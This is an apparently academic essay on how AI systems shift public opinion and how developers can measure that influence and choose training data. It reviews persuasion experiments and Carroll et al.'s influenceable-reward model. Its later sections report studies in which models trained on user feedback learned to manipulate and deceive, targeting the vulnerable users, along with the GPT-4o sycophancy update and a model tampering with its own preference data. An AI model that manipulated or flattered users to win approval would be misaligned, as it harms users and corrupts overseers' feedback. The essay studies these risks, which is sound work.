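Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about where retraining ends up. He assumes that the average answer to each question has a part that does not depend on the model, the stable signal, and a part that follows the model's current prediction:

average answer = signal + s · (current prediction)

If s is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, so that each new prediction is the average answer divided by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges to

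signal / (1 + δ − s)

whenever s lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore control any amount of influence. Suppose the signals for two reforms are 0.08 and 0.04, s is 1.5 and δ is 1. The predictions settle at 0.16 and 0.08. People's ranking of the reforms survives, and so does the ratio of 2 to 1, but the sizes depend on a penalty that the developer chose. This is enough for an AI that only has to rank options. It is not enough for the weight on equality, where the size is what the developer wants to know.

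Even the ranking may change if the AI is more persuasive on some subjects than on others. For example, if the signals are 0.10 and 0.06, and s is 0.5 for the first subject and 0.8 for the second, the predictions without a penalty settle at 0.20 and 0.30, which reverses the order. Hardt allows for influence that differs in this way and notes that the stable point may then lie in a different direction from the signal.

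A more serious difficulty for a developer is that a constant bias in the AI looks exactly like a fixed feature of the public. In the example with the slant, the part of the average that does not vary with the AI's weight is (1 − s)·b + s·d. At s = 0.8 this is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, so a third of what looks like stable signal comes from the AI's own slant.

The same problem affects Hardt's results on language models that train partly on their own output. He proves that a fixed share of fresh data in every round, however small, eventually removes the influence of the starting model, provided the fresh data come from a source the model does not affect. A new survey of people who use the AI does not meet this condition, even though its answers are recent and come from humans. If a fifth of the answers in each round came from people the AI had not influenced, the stable weight in the example would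 be 0.49 instead of 0.60.

Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to predict where the loop will settle, because each change in the weight is a fixed multiple of the one before. The weights 0.400, 0.440 and 0.472 differ by 0.040 and 0.032, and the ratio of these changes is s = 0.8. The signal is 0.440 − 0.8 × 0.400 = 0.12, so the stable weight is 0.12/(1 − 0.8) = 0.60. A developer could calculate this after two rounds of retraining, without deploying any later models.

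Sampling error makes the forecast rough. If people's unaided views have a standard deviation of 0.25 and 1,000 people answer each survey, the estimate of s could easily fall between 0.69 and 0.91, and the forecast between about 0.53 and 0.84. If opinion is also changing for reasons unrelated to the AI, the ratio no longer measures the AI's influence.

Even with perfect data, a developer may be unable to tell whether retraining is moving the AI toward the public's unaided view or away from it. Suppose that view had been 0.60 all along, the AI had no slant, and the developer had started it at 0.40 by mistake. With s = 0.8, the weights would again be 0.400, 0.440 and 0.472, on their way to 0.60. Retraining would then be correcting the developer's error, whereas with the slant it moves the AI away from what people would have chosen. Because the two records are identical in every round, a developer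 without a survey from before deployment needs answers from people the AI has not influenced to tell the two cases apart.

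## Measuring how far AI systems change people's judgments

The drift in the example depends on s, which is how far people follow the AI. The values used so far, such as 0.8, are only illustrations. Experiments give a rough idea of the real value of s, but in most of them researchers told an AI to argue for one side, so the results are better evidence about deliberate persuasion than about everyday use.

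### When an AI tries to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, moved about 9 to 12 points towards the model's side (0.09 to 0.12 on the 0–1 scale of the earlier examples). A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

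Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models on 6,923 people and followed the participants for longer. Three of their four experiments covered opinions on ten British policies, and the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Among the 2,782 people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

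These results suggest that s is much smaller than 0.8 for a single conversation. If people started at 50 and the AI argued for 100, a shift of 12.9 points would mean s = 0.26, and the 1.9 points left months later would mean s = 0.04. In the earlier example, a slant of 0.05 would move the stable weight by 0.018 or 0.002, instead of 0.20. But people who use an AI every day have many conversations with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

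People's choice of candidate seems harder to change than their views on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could weaken participants' political attitudes but not strengthen them. This counts somewhat against the lock-in hypothesis, which requires people to grow more certain, although that hypothesis concerns repeated exchanges over a long period.

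### Moral judgments

Studies of moral judgment are closer to what a developer would ask the public, but they are much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each participant discussed four acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one.

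When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later, though these figures come from only 26 people. The immediate shifts were about 6% and 16% of the scale. Ratings barely changed for acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

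The design makes these shifts hard to interpret, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Unusually high or low answers tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so these movements could have cancelled each other out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing.

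In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One followed deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and the other followed utilitarianism, which judges them by total well-being. Each version applied one standard consistently, so it resembles an AI trained on a learned criterion. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas about harmful acts with one of the versions and judged each act themselves.

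The harm led to a better overall outcome in only half the dilemmas. Comparing the two halves separates utilitarian from deontological tendencies. If someone rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 cases where it brings no overall benefit and in 5 of the 10 where it does, her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her deontological score is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people took the test alone and then, a week later, with one of the two AIs. With the AIs, the two groups' scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological measure and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, when people took the test alone again, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. This experiment had no group without an AI, but each group's scores had also moved from their own starting point. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group without an AI, and each AI again moved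 people towards its own theory. The effects are large, but people were judging the exact cases they had just discussed.

Advice can change people's judgments without any discussion. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans a short piece of advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and the participants' judgments moved towards the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger would pay $300. Among 189 people in Britain, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Everyone received advice, so the 13 points are the difference between two groups advised in opposite directions, and the shift from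 people's unaided view could be about half that.

In a second experiment with 490 people, answers changed by an average of 18.5 points after the advice. This average counts movement in either direction, and the experiment again had no group without advice. It therefore includes the ordinary instability that Ghafouri and colleagues found in people's ratings, as well as any influence from the AI.

Landes and colleagues also found that people followed the advice equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human philosopher, and whether the AI had earlier given them sensible or absurd advice. In a third experiment, recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than recommendations with no reasons. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still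 moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. To estimate the trust parameter in the lock-in model, a developer should therefore measure how much people's answers change rather than asking how much they trust the AI.

### Influence without an argument

An AI can shift opinion without anyone intending it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, which were factually accurate and written without instructions to take a side. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, the average opinion on related issues was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o, a difference of 0.025 when converted to a 0–1 scale.

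This is probably the closest published figure to the slant in the earlier example, but it is tentative. It comes from two events, and people gave their opinions immediately after reading. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. Summaries they deliberately gave a liberal framing had about twice the effect of the default ones.

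Framing can also change what people choose. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot while deciding whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the question around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who used a neutral one.

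Writing with an AI has a similar effect. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* gives the abstract of a newer study, which found that such suggestions change attitudes more than similar material presented as static text. Most of the study's participants did not notice the bias or its influence, and warning them about it before or after did not reduce the effect.

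A developer therefore cannot measure influence by asking people whether the AI has changed their minds. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment also found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

### Answers that an AI wrote

An AI's views can also enter the data without changing anyone's mind, if respondents let it write their answers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists this among the ways feedback loops can form. These respondents are real people who want to save time, unlike the invented respondents in a campaign. If 10% of respondents paste in an AI's view of 0.60, and the rest answer for themselves and average 0.40, the survey average will be 0.42.

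The best estimates suggest that about a third of online respondents use a language model to help with written answers at least sometimes. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used one for a summarising task, although only 44 workers took part. In a later survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they had used one to help with open-ended questions. Both estimates predate current models. Neither measures how many people use an AI to rank responses or move a slider, and they have less reason to because those tasks take so little effort.

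A developer can estimate how much AI use changes the answers in its own exercise by disabling copy and paste for a random half of respondents. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled it for everyone in their 2026 experiments. If the two halves give different average answers, pasted text is a likely cause. The difference is a minimum estimate, because people who can't paste can still retype an AI's answer or let an AI agent fill in the form.

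### Withholding the AI at random

The developer can measure changes in people's own views by giving the AI to a randomly chosen group, withholding it from others, and later asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. The developer can draw names from a waiting list for a new product, or pay a random half of a group of volunteers to stop using an existing one for a while.

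A short break from the AI does not restore the views people would have had without it. If 40% of the influence remains after a month, as it roughly did with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people who stop for a month will differ from those who continue by only 60% of the true effect. A true shift of 0.02 would be measured as 0.012.

The developer can also measure s without finding people who avoid the AI, by randomly assigning people to versions of it with different values. Suppose one version gives equality a weight of 0.40 and another gives it 0.50, and the weights in their users' later answers average 0.44 and 0.52. A difference of 0.10 between the versions produced a difference of 0.08 in the answers, so s is 0.8.

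This still does not separate the AI's slant from the public's own view, both of which contribute to the signal of 0.12 in the earlier example. A group without the AI lets us separate them. If that group averages 0.40, the public's view accounts for 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 of the signal, and the remaining 0.04 implies a slant of 0.04/0.8 = 0.05.

### How many people to ask

A developer should be able to detect a shift of about 0.02, since the effect that lasted for months in the 2026 experiments and the effect of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were both about that size. A shift this small matters if it recurs. If people begin each round from their latest opinion, ten such shifts would move the average by 0.2.

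For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives these numbers:

| Shift to detect | People in each group |
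|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 392 |
| 0.02 | 2,450 |
| 0.01 | 9,800 |

A developer looking for a shift of 0.02 needs about 2,500 people in each group. Lyu and colleagues calculate that their first experiment could reliably detect a difference between groups as small as 0.45 standard deviations, which would be 0.11 on this scale. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect the smaller shifts that a developer most needs to find.

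Asking everyone the same question before the experiment reduces the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies that number by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, about 1,250 people in each group are enough.

Other problems increase the number of participants needed. If half the people who should go without the AI use it anyway, and everyone in the other group uses it, the average difference between the groups is half as large and the developer needs four times as many people. Some participants will also miss later surveys. In the 2026 follow-up, about 69% of the participants in the three opinion experiments returned, so a developer expecting the same rate would have to recruit about 3,600 people to end up with 2,500.

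Dropout can also bias the result if the AI affects who returns. Suppose 75% of the people with the AI return but only 70% of those without it. The developer can compare the groups twice, removing the surplus (one in fifteen of the first group's answers) from the top of the scale the first time and from the bottom the second. If both comparisons show a shift, the difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the result. Hackenburg and colleagues used bounds of this kind to check their comparison of AI and human persuaders.

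### Before and after a release

A developer who cannot withhold the AI can survey the same people before and after its release. The first survey also records what they thought before the AI could affect their opinions, which nobody can reconstruct later.

A change between the two rounds could still have other causes, such as an election or a scandal, so if the average answer rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the developer cannot tell how much of the rise the AI caused. Suppose the AI is not yet available in some regions, and the average there rises from 0.40 to 0.43. The best estimate of the AI's effect is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, assuming opinion would have changed equally in both places without the AI. Choosing at random which regions get the AI first makes that assumption more reasonable. The WildChat analysis, which compared users' messages before and after new versions of GPT, had no such regions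 to compare.

Answering the questions once may affect how people answer later, because it makes them think about the subject. The developer can check for this by adding new people to the second round.

### Heavy and light users

Comparing people who use the AI a lot with people who rarely use it is easy, but it can show an effect where none exists. Suppose people under 40 give equality an average weight of 0.50, older people give it 0.35, and the AI influences nobody. If 80% of heavy users and 30% of light users are under 40, heavy users will average 0.47 and light users 0.395. This gap of 0.075 is nearly four times the shift the developer is looking for.

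The developer can correct for age by comparing people of the same age, but it cannot correct for traits it has not measured. People may use an AI more because they already agree with it, for example, or because they are more open to changing their minds. Selection can also hide a real effect if heavy users began with views that differed from the AI's.

A panel from before the release also helps. If the future heavy users were already 0.075 higher than the others, the later gap is not evidence of influence. If the gap grows to 0.095, the extra 0.02 might be evidence of it, though younger people's views could have been changing faster anyway.

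### Questions the AI has not discussed

The developer can also include questions on subjects that people rarely discuss with the AI. If heavy and light users differ as much on those subjects as on others, the differences probably come from who the users are rather than what the AI told them.

This test assumes that influence stays within the subjects people discuss, but the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that it may not. After discussing moral dilemmas with an AI, participants rated 11 proposed policies on subjects the AI had not raised, such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. Talking to the deontological AI made people more deontological, and those with stronger deontological views were less willing to vote for any of the policies. The utilitarian AI also changed people's moral views, but that change had no significant effect on their opinion of any policy.

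The evidence for this spillover is indirect. The random assignment shows that the AI changed people's moral scores, but the link from those scores to policies is a correlation, which other differences between people could explain. Still, possible spillover means that a gap on an undiscussed question could come from either selection or influence that has spread. A randomised experiment rules out selection, so researchers can use answers to its undiscussed questions to measure how far the influence spreads.

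### When almost everyone has used it

All these comparisons become harder as more people use AI. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If 90% of a country's adults use such systems, a developer would have to contact about 24,500 people at random to find 2,450 who do not. Those people would also differ from the rest of the public, perhaps by being older, poorer or more suspicious of technology, so their answers wouldn't show what everyone else would have thought without AI.

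People who never use an AI can still absorb its views from friends, colleagues and newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that users bring chatbots into public political arguments, where others read the replies. If users' opinions shift by 0.04 and non-users pick up a quarter of that, comparing the two groups shows a difference of 0.03 and misses the 0.01 shift they share. If non-users pick up all of it, the comparison shows no effect, even though everyone's opinions have shifted by 0.04.

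A developer can capture influence that spreads between people by withholding the AI from whole schools, workplaces or towns chosen at random. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same place tend to think alike. The required number of people is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of people questioned in each place and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between places. With 50 people per town and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the developer would need about 4,850 people in each group, spread over 97 towns. The comparison would still understate the AI's total influence, because people in towns without the AI would read AI-written posts from elsewhere.

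## What to train on when the AI has changed opinions

A developer that has measured its AI's influence on public opinion still has to choose which opinions to train the next version on. It also has to check that training does not reward the AI for changing opinions.

### Why training can reward influence

Suppose people on average want equality to have a weight of 0.40, the AI gives it 0.60, and the developer scores the AI by how close the two numbers are. Training can improve the score by lowering the AI's weight to 0.40, or by making the AI better at persuading people that 0.60 is right. Either way, the AI's weight would match the public's average in a later survey. If some other part of training favours 0.60, the persuasive AI gets the higher total score.

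This incentive appears when the developer uses approval after deployment to choose between versions, or trains on that approval directly. If one version happens to win people over to its own values, it scores better and the developer keeps it, even if nobody intended the persuasion. Refitting the AI to each new survey, as in the retraining formula, does not create this incentive, because the fit takes people's answers as given.

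### A person whose views can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges the AI, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

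Their main example is Bob. In each round, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer in the next round, or does nothing, which leaves him with his natural view or returns him to it. The two possible Bobs value these actions differently:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

No behaviour is best according to both Bobs, so the developer has to decide whose values count. The next table compares an AI that always does nothing with one that always shows conspiracy theories, when Bob starts with his natural view.

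| View that scores every round | Two rounds: nothing / showing | Three rounds: nothing / showing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial view | 20 / −200 | 30 / −300 |
| Bob's current view in each round | 20 / 0 | 30 / 100 |
| Bob's final view | 20 / 200 | 30 / 300 |

Leaving Bob alone is always better by his initial view, and converting him is always better by his final view. By his current view, converting him loses 110 points in the first round and gains 90 in each later one, so leaving him alone is better over two rounds but converting him is better over three.

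Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible views and cannot return to the first. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score after the change than it ever could before, scoring it by people's current views rewards the change over a long enough period. A short period is not safe either, because an AI that looks only one step ahead ignores later losses. For example, a misleading headline can get a click today but lose the reader's trust later.

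Scoring by current views can even reward a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose her natural view gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while her influenced view gives them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in either state. Yet three rounds of inaction earn 15 points, while influencing her for two rounds and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence makes her rate both actions higher. A developer that trains on satisfaction ratings could reward its AI for the same kind of influence.

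### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the views used to score the AI. The last column shows which behaviour towards Bob scores best under each, if he starts with his natural view and the period is at least three rounds.

| Notion | How it scores the AI | Best behaviour towards Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the view he holds at each moment | Convert him |
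| Final reward | By the view he holds at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | By the view he held at the start | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views he would have held without the AI | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his current views, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | By his current view of the next step only | Leave him alone |
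| Privileged reward | By one view that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice |
| ParetoUD | By every view he could reach, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Leave him alone |

ParetoUD (short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) also requires the AI to pick, from the behaviours that pass the first test, one that it cannot improve according to one view without making it worse according to another.

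Most of these notions protect Bob, but some do so only because he starts as a non-believer. If he had started as a believer, initial and myopic reward would both favour keeping him one. Under initial reward, the AI would even convert him back if he lost his belief.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial view can also reward the AI for changing that view. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. Pushing him into poetry scores highest under three objectives (initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward) because Derek values the result while he is still ambitious, even though he later comes to dislike it.

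Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both leave Derek alone, but mainly because they favour inaction. Inaction is best in all five of Carroll and colleagues' examples under constrained real-time reward, and in four of them under ParetoUD. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably lead to inaction in many real situations too. A tutor that never changed what its students cared about would satisfy the constraint, but few people would want such a tutor.

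A better formula cannot fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and has an AI fitness trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge while tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same numbers and possible changes as Bob's. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob, and no formula that uses only those numbers can treat the two cases differently. The developer also needs to know how a view changed, not only who approves of the change.

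These are simple, invented cases, and the model assumes that the developer knows every view a person could reach. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group's collective preferences, but they leave that extension to others. They compare recommendation systems that optimise clicks over time to real-time reward. They compare standard RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. In a public exercise, training on the newest survey resembles final reward, and always training on the first survey resembles initial reward.

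### Models trained on approval

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to exploit this kind of incentive. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while treating the rest appropriately.

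An auditor could easily miss such targeting. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none. But the researchers simulated the users and decided how many would be vulnerable, so the experiment does not show how often a real product would encounter users it could manipulate.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

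According to OpenAI's list of likely causes, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a further explanation, that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it after good results in A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions.

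In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave an early assessment of the causes, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As with the misleading headline, looking only at the short term hides a later harm. The case shows that users can approve of a response that is bad for them, and that comparing versions by approval can make the problem worse. It is not evidence that GPT-4o changed anyone's values.

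Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training harder on a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are more common among the starting model's highest-scoring responses than among its responses overall. For example, if 20% of all the model's responses agree with a user's false claim but 40% of the top-scoring ones do, training towards the top scores increases agreement. In experiments on several models and datasets, this imbalance predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

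*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have often repeated this explanation without testing it. It finds that sycophancy arises mainly in two earlier stages of training, first on large amounts of text and then on example answers. Both findings could be right, since training on preferences can amplify a tendency the model already has. A developer who stopped using approval data might therefore still have a sycophantic model, and should test for sycophancy after each stage.

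Sycophancy could also distort public opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If an AI reassures both sides, each may grow more certain while the average opinion stays the same. The experiment in which GPT-4 could weaken political attitudes but not strengthen them is some evidence against this. A developer can check by measuring the spread of opinion and people's confidence as well as the average. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can also influence the preference data used to train it, since annotators choose between responses that the model wrote.

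### Choosing which answers to use

A developer who avoids rewarding the AI for influencing people must still decide which answers to train on. Suppose the public's average weight on equality was 0.40 before the AI's release and is 0.50 a few years later. Public debate unrelated to the AI accounts for 0.05 of the increase, accurate facts that people learned from the AI account for 0.03, and the AI's habit of giving the arguments for equality first accounts for 0.02. A developer who wanted to remove only the effect of the ordering would train on 0.48.

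The developer doesn't know this breakdown. The table shows what five practical choices would give if each worked as intended.

| Choice | Weight used in training |
|---|---|
| Keep the answers from before release | 0.40 |
| Ask only people with little exposure to the AI | 0.45 |
| Ask people after informed deliberation | 0.48 |
| Retrain rarely and publish comparisons | 0.40 until the next retraining, then 0.50 |
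| Subtract the measured influence | 0.45 |

**Answers from before release** cannot reflect the AI's influence, although other companies' systems may already have affected them. But a developer who trains only on these answers ignores every later change of mind, including the 0.05 that came from public debate. The old survey also leaves out people who were children at the time and questions that nobody had thought to ask. An AI trained on fixed views can still change people, as Derek's case shows. Keeping the old answers for comparison is more useful than training on them permanently.

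**People with little exposure** can take part in public debate, so their answers include changes that would have happened without the AI, but not what others learned from it, even when that was true and relevant. These people may also have differed from the public all along. If their average rose from 0.31 before release to 0.36 now, training on 0.36 would introduce a much larger error than the AI's influence did. With a survey from before release, the developer can instead add their change of 0.05 to the public's original 0.40, which gives 0.45. Even then, people who rarely use the AI would determine its values, and those who know its faults from experience would have no say.

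**Informed deliberation** means inviting a random sample of the public to hear several sides, question experts and discuss the issue before they answer. It tests changed opinions against counterarguments, whether an AI or a neighbour changed them. In the example, people would keep the facts they had learned, and hearing the arguments in a balanced order would undo the effect of the slant.

But the people who write the briefing can introduce their own slant. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking for a preference always helps to form it. A developer could commission two briefings from independent teams and assign participants to them at random. Cost also limits the number of participants. If 150 people take part and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error is about 0.04, twice the effect of the slant. People who did not attend may also see little reason to accept a conclusion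 they didn't reach themselves.

**Retraining less often** gives a feedback loop fewer chances to build up. In the earlier example with s = 0.8 and a slant of 0.05, retraining every three months moves the AI's weight from 0.40 to 0.57 in two years, while retraining once a year moves it to 0.47. Both schedules would eventually reach 0.60, and people who spend longer with each version may follow it more closely. Before each retraining, the developer can publish the old and new answers, the answers of a group without the AI, and examples of how the new version would behave differently.

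These comparisons let outsiders object, but people who now hold the new view have little reason to. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, who would ask the developer to keep him as he is. Legitimate changes have to wait for the next retraining, which then lets in the illegitimate ones too. If the retraining date is published, campaigns also know when to organise.

**Subtracting the measured influence** requires an experiment. With 2,450 people in each group, the developer could estimate the AI's effect of 0.05 to within about 0.014 and subtract it from the latest average of 0.50 to get 0.45. This removes the effect of the accurate facts people learned as well as the effect of the AI's slant. To separate the two, the developer could randomly give some people a version that teaches the same facts but varies the order of the arguments. If users of that version average 0.48 and users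 of the ordinary version average 0.50, the developer can subtract just 0.02.

The correction will be too small if the AI's influence spreads to people who don't use it. It also adjusts an average, so it doesn't show which of two responses each person would have chosen without that influence. This makes it hard to apply to the comparisons used to train a reward model. The corrected answer is one that nobody gave. A developer could be tempted to label opinions it dislikes as the AI's influence and subtract them, so it should publish its method before it sees the results.

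### Does approval count if the AI produced it?

The choice between these methods depends partly on a moral disagreement. One side holds that people improve their moral views through argument and experience, and that an argument is no worse because an AI made it. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An AI trained permanently on the 1958 answers would have preserved a prejudice that most people later gave up.

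Kanwal and Tran give other examples of influence that many people accept. Schools teach tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Feminist and critical race scholars have argued that unequal power shapes what people want, so people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what they should have. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developer trains the chatbot on that view, it may encourage those patterns even though he would later have questioned them.

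The other side holds that consent cannot justify a system that produced it. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly argued that political power cannot gain legitimacy from beliefs it imposed by coercion. A chatbot does not usually coerce anyone, but part of the reasoning still applies. In the earlier example, the direction of a small slant decided whether the public ended up agreeing with an AI whose weight was 0.60 or one whose weight was 0.20, so the public's approval is not evidence for either weight.

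Defenders of influence can reply that if having an outside cause disqualified a belief, nobody's beliefs would count. Children raised in different religions, for example, often come to endorse the one they were taught. Critics can answer that parents and teachers are numerous and disagree with one another, whereas one AI can push hundreds of millions of people in the same direction. The company behind the AI may also profit when people agree with it.

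Both sides should care whether people would have approved of whatever the AI argued for. A developer can test this by randomly assigning people to versions of the AI with opposite slants. If each group adopts its version's values, their approval mostly reflects which version they received. If both groups reach the same conclusion, the reasons probably mattered more than the slant. In the Hong Kong experiment, chatbots made people's moral judgments harsher or more lenient, depending on the chatbots' instructions. If a developer could get approval for opposite conclusions this way, that approval is poor evidence for either conclusion.

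### Five limits on influence, applied to one case

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how they do it. In their framework, a developer tries to improve people's well-being over time but rules out any behaviour that breaks one of five constraints. They leave the constraints' thresholds open and do not claim that these five are the only correct ones.

Suppose Grace's preferred weight on equality rises from 0.40 to 0.60 during a year of using an AI, while that of similar people without the AI rises to 0.45. Grace had believed that a housing benefit reached most poor families, but she learned from the AI that it reaches only a quarter. The AI also always gave the arguments for equality first. She is happy with her new view.

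The first constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Grace meets it if her new view fits her other commitments. But an AI could make someone's views coherent by changing all of them, so meeting the constraint is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate.

The test for reflective endorsement is whether a person would reject what happened, judging by the preferences they hold at the end. Grace would not reject it, and neither would Bob after his conversion. The constraint helps catch changes that people regret, but it has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window instead, though this would help only if the person's view might change back.

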